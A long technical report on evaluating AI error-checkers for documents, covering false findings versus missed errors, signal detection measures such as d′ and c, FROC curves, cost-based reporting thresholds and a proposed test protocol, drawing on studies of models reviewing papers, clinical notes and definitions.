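The 83.2 percent is hard to compare with the figures from FIND because a second GPT-5 call had removed the findings it classed as false before anyone graded them. Bianchi and colleagues had also told the checker to report only objective mistakes, and the graded papers were ones in which it had flagged something as serious. They don't report how often two graders agreed on whether a mistake was real. They do report that the checker classed 76 of the confirmed mistakes as serious and the humans classed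 86, with 62 in common.

The checker's recall was weaker than its precision. It missed two in five planted mistakes, averaged over three runs on each altered paper, and about one in six of its findings on the published papers was false.

### Four kinds of unmatched finding

A finding outside the answer key can be a real error. In the draft of the FIND paper, a table of computing times listed a total of 6 hours for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 420 documents at 2.1 minutes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the mismatch, since 420 documents at that rate would take 14.7 hours. Simple arithmetic confirms the error, but an answer key made up of planted errors would not include it.

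Gemini 2.5 Pro also noticed that the draft labelled its Project Gutenberg books "PG" in some tables and "PGS" in others, and never defined "PGS". The tables were consistent, because "PGS" deliberately marked books that the models might have seen in training, but readers had no way of knowing that. Graders might disagree about whether to call this an error, a helpful comment or a false alarm.

Some findings outside the answer key are misreadings of real text, and Bianchi and colleagues give several examples. One paper used the letter Z for a vector of probabilities and defined it clearly. The checker reported that Z was not a probability vector, probably because other papers tend to use that letter for something else. In another paper, the checker paired an "else" with the wrong "if" because the layout that showed which belonged together had been lost.

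A checker can invent a finding by reporting a passage that is nowhere in the document, such as the "quantum-powered toaster" that a model claimed to have found in *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026).

An answer key cannot separate these kinds of findings because it has one category for everything it does not list. A disproved theorem counts the same as a toaster that is not in the document. When the checker has to quote its evidence, a simple program can pick out much of the nonexistent text by searching the document for each quotation. A reader has to check the other kinds, sometimes using outside sources. For example, the checker reported that a paper had given the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs instead of 0.3 million. The grader could confirm this error only from knowledge of the dataset.

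Text extraction makes the search less reliable. One of the papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked gave an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The software that converted the page to text dropped the square root, and the checker correctly objected to the resulting 1/n. A search of the converted text would find that expression even though it isn't on the original page. The finding is false as a claim about the paper, but the mistake came from the conversion software, not the language model.

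*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common each kind of unmatched finding is, though on a looser task. Its system looks for unstated limitations in papers, and 40.3 percent of its findings matched a reference list drawn from peer reviews and later citations. A manual check of 100 unmatched findings classed 40 as correct but more specific than the list, 27 as plausible, 20 as limitations the paper had already stated, and 13 as factually wrong. If that sample is typical, counting the correct ones would raise precision from 40 to 64 percent, and adding the plausible ones would raise it to 80. Whether something is a limitation is more a matter of opinion than whether a sum is wrong, so the debatable share is probably higher here than for a checker of financial tables.

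Zubeldia and colleagues classify findings on unaltered papers as confirmed, false or ambiguous. For most of the systems they tested, fewer than 10 percent of the findings were clearly false, but the rest include ambiguous findings as well as confirmed ones. A panel of language models gave many of the verdicts, so the figure depends on how well those models judge.

### Counting hallucinations by matching alone

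Counting only the findings that match an answer key can greatly understate a checker's precision. Suppose someone had planted one error in each of the 60 papers that Bianchi and colleagues graded, and the checker had found 36 of them (60 percent) while reporting the same 316 other findings. Counting only the planted errors as correct would give a precision of 36 out of 352, or about 10 percent. Human graders confirmed 263 of the other findings, and including those would raise the precision to 299 out of 352, or 85 percent.

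The same score would also be misleading about the misses. The checker would have overlooked 24 planted errors, and all 24 replies would count as hallucinations because it reported something on each of those papers. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of the full sample of 2,500 published papers. On documents like these, such a checker's misses would hardly ever be scored as omissions, however cautious or careless it was. Whether a miss counts as an omission or a hallucination then depends on how many other errors the document contains.

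This affects comparisons between models. Suppose a weak model reads a paper and reports nothing, while a better model misses the same target error but finds a genuine mistake elsewhere. Matching against the answer key counts the first reply as an omission and the second as a hallucination, although the better model invented nothing and its reply is more useful to the author. Any rise in hallucinations measured by matching, including the one that Li and colleagues describe in ScholScan, could therefore consist partly of real discoveries. That part should be small for short texts that experts have checked line by line, and large for long papers and filings that nobody has audited.

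Low published figures for precision call for the same caution. Son and colleagues count every unmatched finding as wrong, and none of the models they tested on 83 flawed papers got above 6.1 percent precision. A checker could score that low because nearly all its findings are wrong, or because it mostly reports real but lesser faults that are missing from the answer keys, which list only the errors that led to a correction or retraction.

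### About one false finding per document

Only some of the unmatched findings are real discoveries. On FIND, experts judged that nearly half of the findings they graded were not real inconsistencies and that a third were not even useful. The experts knew the subject and had settled their disagreements, so a poor answer key cannot explain these judgments.

GPT-5 made about one false finding per document in all three sets, with 0.9 to 1.2 on FIND, 1.2 on the preprints, and 0.9 on the published AI papers. Its precision varied more, from about 53 to 83 percent, largely because the number of real errors varied. It found about 1.4 to 1.7 real errors per document on FIND, including the planted one, compared with 2.7 confirmed errors per preprint and 4.4 per published paper. A document with no errors might still get about one false finding.

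Mathematical findings may be the least reliable, though the evidence conflicts. Zubeldia and colleagues pooled the leading systems' findings on unaltered papers and classed 30 percent of the mathematical ones as false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent for general issues. Bianchi and colleagues also studied machine-learning papers, and 54 percent of their checker's findings across the full sample concerned formulas or proofs. If the graded papers had a similar mix, about 170 of the 316 findings were mathematical. At a 67 percent false rate, more than 110 of those would be false, but the human graders rejected only 53 findings of all types. The second GPT-5 call may have removed many false findings before grading. Alternatively, Zubeldia and colleagues' machine-learning verdicts may have been too harsh, since they came from an automatic algebra checker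 the team had built for Skepthical.

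## How can both failures be measured without confusing skill with caution?

A checker can reach perfect recall by reporting an error in every document, or avoid all false alarms by never reporting anything. A score based only on recall or only on false alarms can therefore improve even if the checker gets no better at telling documents with errors from those without.

Scores that combine precision and recall can still confuse skill with a readiness to report errors. The most common is F1, which equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. If half the documents in a test contain an error, a checker that flags them all has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. On one such test, described below, Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 0.657. When errors are rare, accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, can favor a checker that reports too few. If one document in a hundred is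 faulty, a checker that never reports an error is right 99 percent of the time.

### Two numbers instead of one

Signal detection theory measures discrimination, the ability to tell a signal from noise, separately from the threshold for reporting one. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as hearing a tone in noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how the theory helped explain why radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, a problem that the president of a radiologists' society noted in 1949. Part of the reason was that some radiologists called an image abnormal more readily than others.

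The theory assumes that each document gives the checker some amount of evidence of an error. Faulty documents give more on average, but the amounts vary, and some sound documents look more suspicious than some faulty ones. The checker says "yes" when the evidence exceeds its threshold. Two rates describe the result. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty documents in which the checker reports any error, and F is the false-alarm rate on clean documents. From these come a measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of the threshold, c:

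d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the normal curve below which that share lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. If the evidence from faulty and clean documents forms two normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres, and c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. A d′ of 0 means the checker cannot tell faulty documents from clean ones. A positive c means it is cautious about reporting errors, and a negative c means it reports them readily.

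The three checkers below have the same discrimination, although their hit rates range from 69 to 93 percent.

| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of faulty and clean documents. If a checker flags all ten faulty documents and two of ten clean ones, the corrected rates are 10.5/11 and 2.5/11, and d′ is 2.4.

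### The calculation on real results

*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for two models, GPT-4o and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the figures serve here to show the method. The documents come from ContraDoc, an older collection of 449 texts that contradict themselves and 442 that do not. The texts average about 38 sentences, and each faulty one has a single inconsistent sentence. In one, a kidney donor is 70 although all the donors are supposed to be between 20 and 45.

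Tan and colleagues compared several prompting methods. Direct prompting asks the model once whether the document contradicts itself and requests the contradictory sentences as evidence. Self-consistency repeats that question and takes the majority verdict. Self-criticism (labeled "S-cri" in the study) shows the model the document and its first answer, and tells it to keep the answer if it is very confident and otherwise to update it.

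The table adds d′ and c to their results. The last column converts d′ into how often the model would pick out the faulty document when given one faulty and one clean document.

| Model and method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.763 | 0.399 | 0.97 | −0.23 | 75% |
| GPT-4o, self-consistency | 0.787 | 0.297 | 1.33 | −0.13 | 83% |
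| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 0.670 | 0.144 | 1.50 | 0.31 | 86% |
| Llama 3.2, direct | 0.616 | 0.254 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Llama 3.2, self-consistency | 0.612 | 0.339 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 69% |
| Llama 3.2, self-criticism | 0.267 | 0.119 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 65% |

With direct prompting, GPT-4o and Llama have almost the same d′, but GPT-4o says "yes" more readily. Its hit rate is 15 points higher than Llama's, and it also raises more false alarms. The usual scores rank the same two runs in three different ways. GPT-4o is ahead on F1 (0.697 to 0.657), Llama is ahead on precision (0.704 to 0.642), and the two are tied on accuracy (0.680 and 0.681).

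Self-criticism made both models more cautious, but it improved GPT-4o's discrimination and worsened Llama's. GPT-4o's hit rate fell by 9 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 25. Llama's hit rate fell by 35 points and its false-alarm rate by only 13.5. With about 450 documents of each kind, each d′ has a sampling error of roughly ±0.2, so chance is unlikely to explain either change in d′.

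For comparison, the rates that recent models reached on the short calculations in MedPhysBench correspond to a d′ of at least 3.6.

### When the two curves differ in width

One pair of rates cannot show whether the two curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three small models answering factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The widths differed in all 42 conditions. The curve for wrong answers, which correspond to clean documents, was estimated to be as little as 0.52 times as wide as the curve for right answers.

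If document checking is similar, d′ will rise when a checker merely becomes more cautious. At an assumed ratio of 0.52, GPT-4o with direct prompting could match its self-criticism false-alarm rate of 14.4 percent just by raising its threshold. Its hit rate would then be 62 percent and its d′ 1.36, with no change in the underlying evidence. The actual figures under self-criticism were 67 percent and 1.50, so most of GPT-4o's apparent gain could be caution. Llama's loss is more certain, because extra caution should have raised its d′. The tie between the two models under direct prompting is less certain, because at GPT-4o's false-alarm rate Llama's hit rate would be 69 percent under the same assumption, compared with GPT-4o's 76 percent.

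Suppose the checker rates, from 1 to 6, its confidence that each document contains an error. A researcher can count only the 6s as "yes", then the 5s and 6s, and so on. Each cut-off gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and together these pairs trace a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve measures how well the checker tells documents with errors from those without, and it doesn't assume that the distributions for the two groups have equal widths. With planted errors, a researcher can also measure how often the altered copy gets a higher rating than the original. The checker should rate the two copies in separate sessions so that it can't find the error by comparing them.

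Cacioli found that changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, changed both the threshold and the measured discrimination. A more promising way to move the threshold is to tell the model how common errors are. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can distinguish AI-written from human text, varied the stated share of AI texts between 20, 50 and 80 percent. In theory, this should shift c and leave d′ alone, so it also tests whether the theory fits the model. The study used the same correction for extreme rates.

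### A "yes" can point to the wrong sentence

The hit rate counts every "yes" on a faulty document, even if the checker quotes the wrong sentence. Tan and colleagues also report how often the quoted sentences included the inconsistent one. From these two figures, we can calculate the percentage of faulty documents in each of the three outcomes used in this report.

| Model and method | Target error found | Hallucination | Omission |
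|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 53.6 | 22.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 49.0 | 18.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o, redact-and-retry | 57.1 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.2, direct | 41.2 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.2, self-criticism | 19.6 | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.2, redact-and-retry | 40.8 | 20.8 | 38.4 |

With direct prompting, the two models hallucinated about equally often and differed mainly in their omissions. Some of the replies counted as hallucinations may have been judged too harshly. The answer key lists one sentence per document, so a reply that quoted only the line about donors aged 20 to 45 would count as a miss.

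False alarms on clean documents don't fully predict these hallucinations. Suppose that when GPT-4o missed the target, it reported some other error as often as it reported errors in clean documents. Hallucinations would then make up about 19 percent of its replies to faulty documents with direct prompting and 7 percent with self-criticism. The actual shares were 23 and 18 percent. Under self-criticism, GPT-4o may often have noticed that something was wrong without quoting the right sentence.

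Tan and colleagues' method, redact-and-retry, addresses the problem of wrong sentences. Whenever the model answers "yes", a program deletes the sentences it quoted and asks again about the remaining text, until the model answers "no". In a last call, the model filters all the quoted sentences and must keep at least one. Before filtering, GPT-4o found the target in 63.4 percent of faulty documents, up from 53.6, but the number of sentences it quoted per flagged document rose from 2.1 to 6.4. Filtering reduced the number of sentences to 2.3 and the share of targets found to 57.1 percent. Llama ended slightly below where it started.

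The method keeps the model's first verdict, so it cannot reduce false alarms. Tan and colleagues also tried a filter that could change the verdict to "no" by rejecting every quoted sentence. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate fell from 39.9 to 35.6 percent, but its hit rate also fell, from 76.3 to 71.2 percent. That gives a d′ of 0.93 and a c of −0.10, so the filter raised the threshold for answering "yes" without improving discrimination. The filter's prompt contained the quoted sentences but not the document, so the model had little new information.

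### Documents with several errors

A yes-or-no verdict is even less informative when a document has more than one error. Tan and colleagues joined pairs of faulty ContraDoc texts to make 224 documents with two errors each. With direct prompting, GPT-4o flagged 87.7 percent of them, and its d′ rose from 0.97 to 1.42. But it found only 35.1 percent of the errors, down from 53.6 percent, and never found both errors in one document. The joined documents were twice as long as the clean ones, so a model that flags long texts more often would have seemed to discriminate better.

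Radiologists have the same problem, because a scan can show several lesions or none. They use the free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve. The method grew out of experiments in the 1960s in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a tone, without knowing how many to expect. As *The FROC paradigm and visual search* explains, the vertical axis shows the share of all lesions that the reader located, and the horizontal axis shows the number of false marks per case. Each confidence level gives one point on the curve. For a document checker, errors replace lesions and documents replace cases.

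Suppose a checker reads ten documents with twenty errors in total and marks each finding as high, medium or low confidence.

| Findings counted | Errors located | False findings | Share of errors located | False findings per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 1 | 40% | 0.1 |
| High and medium | 12 | 6 | 60% | 0.6 |
| All | 14 | 20 | 70% | 2.0 |

Someone who also reads the low-confidence findings catches two more real errors but has to reject fourteen false ones. Lowering the threshold moves the checker along its curve, to the right and usually upwards, while better discrimination raises the whole curve. GPT-5's results on FIND are a single point on such a curve. GPT-5.5 had higher recall, but recall alone doesn't show whether it is on a higher curve or further along the same one.

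In this calculation, a document with ten errors counts ten times as much as a document with one. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* corrects for this by weighting lesions so that each patient's weights add up to one. The paper also plots the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean cases with a false mark, on the horizontal axis.

### When a doubtful finding is worth reporting

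These measures describe a checker's threshold but don't say where it ought to be. That depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a possible finding has probability p of being a real error, a false alarm costs A, and a miss costs M. Reporting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × M. Reporting is cheaper when

p > A / (A + M)

If a false finding wastes 10 minutes and a missed error takes 90 minutes to repair later, the threshold for reporting a finding is a 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent, chance that it is real. A finding with a 15 percent chance is worth reporting, since the expected loss is 8.5 minutes if the checker reports it and 13.5 minutes if it doesn't. At a 5 percent chance, the expected loss is 9.5 minutes with reporting and 4.5 minutes without, so the finding is not worth reporting. If the finding concerns a proof and takes three hours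 to test, the threshold rises to 180/(180 + 90), or 67 percent. Using a single threshold for every kind of finding would therefore waste time.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule and notes that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, and an editor may want to see possible errors even when each is probably a false alarm.

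The rule also works backwards, from a threshold to the relative harm of the two errors. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20 percent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, telling a checker to report only what it is at least 90 percent sure of treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, which few editors would intend. If false alarms carry no penalty, as in a test that gives zero for both silence and a wrong report, the threshold falls to zero. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* describes an observer who earns a dollar for marking the position of a sun hidden by clouds and pays nothing for wrong marks, and who will therefore "fill up" the sky with marks.

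The probability has to reflect how common faults are in the documents being checked. Suppose a checker gives a document an 80 percent chance of being faulty, or odds of 4 to 1, and such estimates are accurate on a test where half the documents are faulty. If only one document in a hundred is faulty in actual use, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or about 4 percent, which is below the 10 percent threshold.

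The share of faulty documents can also change which checker is better. Suppose a false alarm wastes 10 minutes, a missed faulty document wastes 90, and every "yes" on a faulty document counts as a catch. At GPT-4o's rates on ContraDoc, the mistakes on 1,000 documents, 50 of them faulty, would waste about 81 hours with direct prompting and 48 with self-criticism. Direct prompting would be worse than using no checker, which would waste 75 hours. If 500 of the documents were faulty, direct prompting would waste less time than self-criticism, at 211 hours against 260.

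### A minimum protocol

A test that measures both failures needs at least the following:

1. **Clean documents.** They should match the faulty ones in length and source, and experts should first search them for natural errors. Fifty are too few for a precise estimate: even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be nearly 6 percent.
2. **Expert review of unmatched findings.** Two or more experts should judge each finding without knowing which checker made it, since the experts who graded findings for FIND often disagreed at first. For borderline matches with the answer key, *The FROC paradigm and visual search* recommends asking an independent specialist rather than applying a rigid rule.
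3. **Separate counts of silence and invention.** The results should give omissions, hallucinations and target errors found as shares of the faulty documents. They should also give the number of invented findings per document, separately for faulty and clean documents.
4. **Stated confidence.** The checker should give a probability for each finding. Researchers can then compare the recall of two checkers at the same number of false findings per document. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, provide confidence intervals for a similar comparison, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Good calibration is not enough, because a checker that gives every finding a 60 percent chance and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell its good findings from its bad ones.
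5. **Repeated runs.** The same model can give different replies to the same document, so each document needs several runs. Ten runs on 50 documents are still a sample of 50 documents, and margins of error should come from resampling whole documents with all their runs. This also allows for findings within one reply that influence each other, whereas the method of Sun and colleagues assumes that they are independent.

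## When do models overlook errors that are there?

A model can fail to report an error for three reasons. The text or figure that reveals the error may not reach the model in usable form, the model may read it without detecting the error, or the model may detect the error but leave it out of the reply. Lowering the threshold for reporting can recover an error that the model detected, but not one on a page it never received. The reply looks the same in all three cases. To find out which one occurred, researchers have to change the input or the prompt, or read the model's explanation of its verdict.

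### Text and figures that do not get through

Some of the documents in FIND were too long for the models and arrived incomplete, and the character-recognition software in ScholScan garbled equations and tables. Models can also fail to use figures that they do receive. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models that can read images, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Mistral's Pixtral-Large, review papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Of these papers, 55 contained a total of 145 planted errors, along with the evidence against them. With an ordinary request for a review, adding the figures to the text lowered Qwen's detection rate from 11 to 6 percent and Pixtral's from 18 to 14 percent, although the figures should have made errors easier to find.

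Nine of the errors conflicted only with a figure, such as a sentence that calls a symmetric distribution strongly skewed. Neither model reliably checked any of these against the image. Half of the reviews written from text alone still described figures, so a remark about a figure is not evidence that the model looked at it.

### Conflicts that the model reads past

Most of the errors in Alharbi's audit were detectable from the text. The table shows how often each model caught three kinds of error when asked for an ordinary review.

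| Error | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| Number that conflicts with the results | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models did best on errors that can be detected from a single sentence. One planted claim was that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". The usual threshold for significance is 0.05, so a model can catch this error without reading anything else. If a sentence says that accuracy falls with depth when it actually rises, a model has to compare the sentence with the results to notice the error.

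Across all types, the models caught 12.1 percent of the errors. Adding an instruction to check numbers against the results and claims against the figures raised this to 22.2 percent. The instruction may have led the models to make comparisons they would otherwise have skipped, or it may just have made them readier to object. Alharbi doesn't report how many false errors the models found in unaltered papers with this prompt, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations. Both models are also far behind current ones, and Pixtral had proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews found them.

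*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on errors chosen to be hard. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter machine-learning papers so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model then looked for the error, and the team discarded every error it found. Only 5 percent of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 proposed passed all the filters. The final benchmark has 713 paper-error pairs, and human annotators judged at least 90 percent of the errors they sampled valid.

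Each model could name up to ten suspect passages per paper, ranked by importance. The table shows how often the error was in the top-ranked passage, or in the top three, six or ten.

| Model | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 6 guesses | 10 guesses | Passages named per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
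| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

The gap between the best and worst models grows from less than 7 points after three guesses to 19 points after ten, largely because some models stopped guessing early. GPT-5 named more than twice as many passages as Gemini, but every model named between 19 and 25 passages for each error it found. Gemini would therefore probably have found more errors with a lower threshold for naming passages. In early trials, Claude Sonnet 3.7 so often reported finding no errors that Xi and colleagues replaced it with Sonnet 4.5.

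Lowering the threshold further brings smaller gains. GPT-5's second and third guesses added about 5 points each, and its seventh through tenth added about 2 points each. Even with ten guesses, it missed 61 percent of the errors. The benchmark has no unaltered papers, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate, and some of the other passages may contain real mistakes.

Some of these misses were partly luck, and one miss doesn't prove that a model can't find an error. The filtering had removed every error that the planting model could find, so GPT-5 had already missed all 265 errors it planted. When it tried again in the main test, it found 31 percent of them. The second attempt was not an exact repeat, because it used the finished PDF instead of the source file and a more lenient rule for matching passages.

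### When the error is something missing

A checker can find a contradiction by comparing two passages and a false statement by testing the claim. When content is missing, the sentences that remain may all be true and read well, so the checker has to work out what else should be there.

Models have trouble noticing missing text even when they can see the original. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with some text removed, and they often failed to identify what was missing. They did worse when fewer pieces were removed. They did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap, which supports one explanation: attention, the mechanism through which these models draw on other parts of a text, has nothing to draw on at a gap. Placeholders can't help with checking a real document, because whoever inserted them would already need to know where the gaps were.

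Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared missing and superfluous items. They gave three Qwen2.5 models lists of words said to share a meaning and asked which words to remove and which to add. Each of 240 lists came in three versions: one correct, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words deleted.

| Model | Added words caught | Deleted words restored | Removals per correct list | Additions per correct list |
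|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The largest model restored more of the deleted words, but it also added nearly five times as many words to correct lists. It seems to have been more ready to add words rather than better at noticing which were missing. Some of its additions may have been synonyms missing from the dictionary that Chen and colleagues used as their standard.

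A second test with GPT-5.1 removed this doubt. The model saw 15 words, a mechanical rule, such as containing a double letter, and a proposed list of the words that satisfied the rule. It caught 94 percent of the wrong additions and restored 64 percent of the deleted words. But it also removed something from 64 percent of correct lists and added something to 54 percent. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 points for wrong additions and 9 points for deletions, and the 9 points could be due to chance. The subtraction doesn't explain the gap, because it is equally harsh on both kinds of error. Restoring a deleted word means naming that exact word, while any addition to a correct list counts as a false alarm, and the same is true of removals.

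A reviewer can test a listed word with one question, but has to think of a missing word before testing it. With all 15 candidates visible, checking each one would find the missing words. On the related task of writing such lists from scratch, GPT-5.1's F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it could reason before answering. Reading more carefully can therefore catch missing words when the reviewer has a complete set of candidates to check.

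### Missing facts in clinical notes

A clinical note doesn't come with a list of facts to check for, but a checker can build one from the transcript of the consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with simply asking a model whether the note was sound. The main test set had 293 notes with one fact removed, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, 202 notes with something added or altered, and 112 clean notes.

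Fox and colleagues first tried eight simple checkers, all using the same GPT-family model with extended reasoning off. The checkers differed in whether they had to look for missing facts, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they ran once or eight times. They measured how often each checker rated a note with an error worse than the same note without it, counting ties as half. The rates were 79 to 94 percent for added or altered facts but only 50 to 63 percent for missing ones, where 50 percent is chance.

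The next table shows how often two of these checkers, and two that listed facts first, flagged a single note. The d′ values follow from the two rates.

| Checker | Flagged notes with a missing fact | Flagged clean notes | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, eight runs | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.27 |
| Score out of ten, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.13 |
| List the facts, then check each, in separate calls | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
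| List the facts, then check each, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

The yes-or-no checker flagged five times as many faulty notes as the scoring one, but also five times as many clean ones. A lower threshold barely helped, because the model could hardly tell faulty notes from clean ones. The checkers that listed facts first were much better at telling them apart, but still missed most of the faulty notes.

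In the version with separate calls, the model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second call drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The model then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The other version gives the same instructions in a single prompt, lets the model reason at length, and takes the majority answer from three runs.

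The list alone accounted for only part of the improvement. On a separate subset, a simple checker correctly ranked 57 percent of the pairs with a missing fact. Adding the list of facts to its prompt raised this to 63 percent, and making it give a verdict on each fact raised it to 79 percent. Allowing the simple checker to reason at greater length, without a list, raised it to 67 percent.

The simple checkers may not fail with every model. A Gemini model with one of the same plain prompts flagged about 20 percent of notes with a missing fact and at most 3.6 percent of clean ones. Its reasoning could not be turned off, so either the model or the reasoning may explain the difference. The better results may also not carry over to other notes. The single-prompt checker flagged every note that scored below ten, a rule chosen after some results were in. It would have flagged 44 percent of the real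 notes from commercial AI scribes in which a review panel had found no error.

### Missing steps in an argument

The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in explanations of moral judgments about 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. They removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or invented a detail. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 30 to 68 percent of the missing steps, but 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions and 50 to 88 percent of the invented details.

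Park and colleagues then tested three prompts for the model they used to label errors. The table adds d′ and the threshold measure c, which is lower for a checker that reports errors more readily.

| Prompt | Missing steps caught | Sound explanations flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Defines the three kinds of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
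| Also says to look for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Defining the errors raised detection by 48 points without adding false alarms, which a lower threshold for reporting errors could not have done alone. The model may have checked more carefully, or it may have already detected the gaps but not classified them as factual or logical errors. Asking specifically about missing premises caught another 11 percent of the missing steps, but it raised the false-alarm rate by 30 points. It also lowered detection of contradictions from 98 to 82 percent and detection of invented details from 99 to 80 percent.

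When asked the same question repeatedly, the model consistently overlooked many of the same missing steps. In a test with five runs per explanation, it caught missing steps in 28.4 percent of runs, and the five runs together caught 42 percent of them at least once. If every missing step had been equally easy to find and the runs had been independent, five runs would have caught 81 percent.

People can have this weakness too. In the same study, 800 crowd workers each judged one explanation. They reported an error in 39 percent of the explanations with a missing step, 69 percent of those with a contradiction and 16 percent of the sound ones. Fox and colleagues cite a different result, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught missing information about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The physicians may have known from their training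 what to expect in a message, but the tasks were too different to be sure that this explains the result.

### Flaws noticed but not reported

A model sometimes calls a text correct but raises an objection to it in its explanation. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. They deleted a phrase from 2,678 and replaced words with similar ones in the other 1,940. The models had to say whether each definition was correct and explain why.

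| Model | Deleted phrases caught | Swapped words caught | Correct definitions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.4% | 83.2% | 25.4% | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 93.9% | 99.0% | 66.8% | 1.33 | −1.10 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 94.4% | 98.7% | 83.7% | 0.79 | −1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.3% | 62.2% | 1.28 | −0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6% | 95.5% | 77.8% | 0.65 | −1.09 |
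| GPT-5 Nano | 87.2% | 96.0% | 67.1% | 0.82 | −0.85 |

Opus 4.6 accepted 37 percent of the false definitions, far more than any other model, largely because it had a higher threshold for calling a definition false. Its d′, which measures how well a model tells false definitions from correct ones, is in the middle of the range. The other models rejected most of the correct definitions as well as the false ones.

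Ejaz and colleagues read Opus's explanations for 50 false definitions it had accepted. In 62 percent of them, Opus had noticed or at least touched on the flaw but still called the definition correct. If it had rejected all such definitions, its detection rate would have risen from 63 to about 86 percent. The estimate is rough because half of the sampled definitions had deleted phrases, compared with about four-fifths of all the false definitions Opus accepted. Nobody knows how many additional correct definitions Opus would have rejected under this stricter standard.

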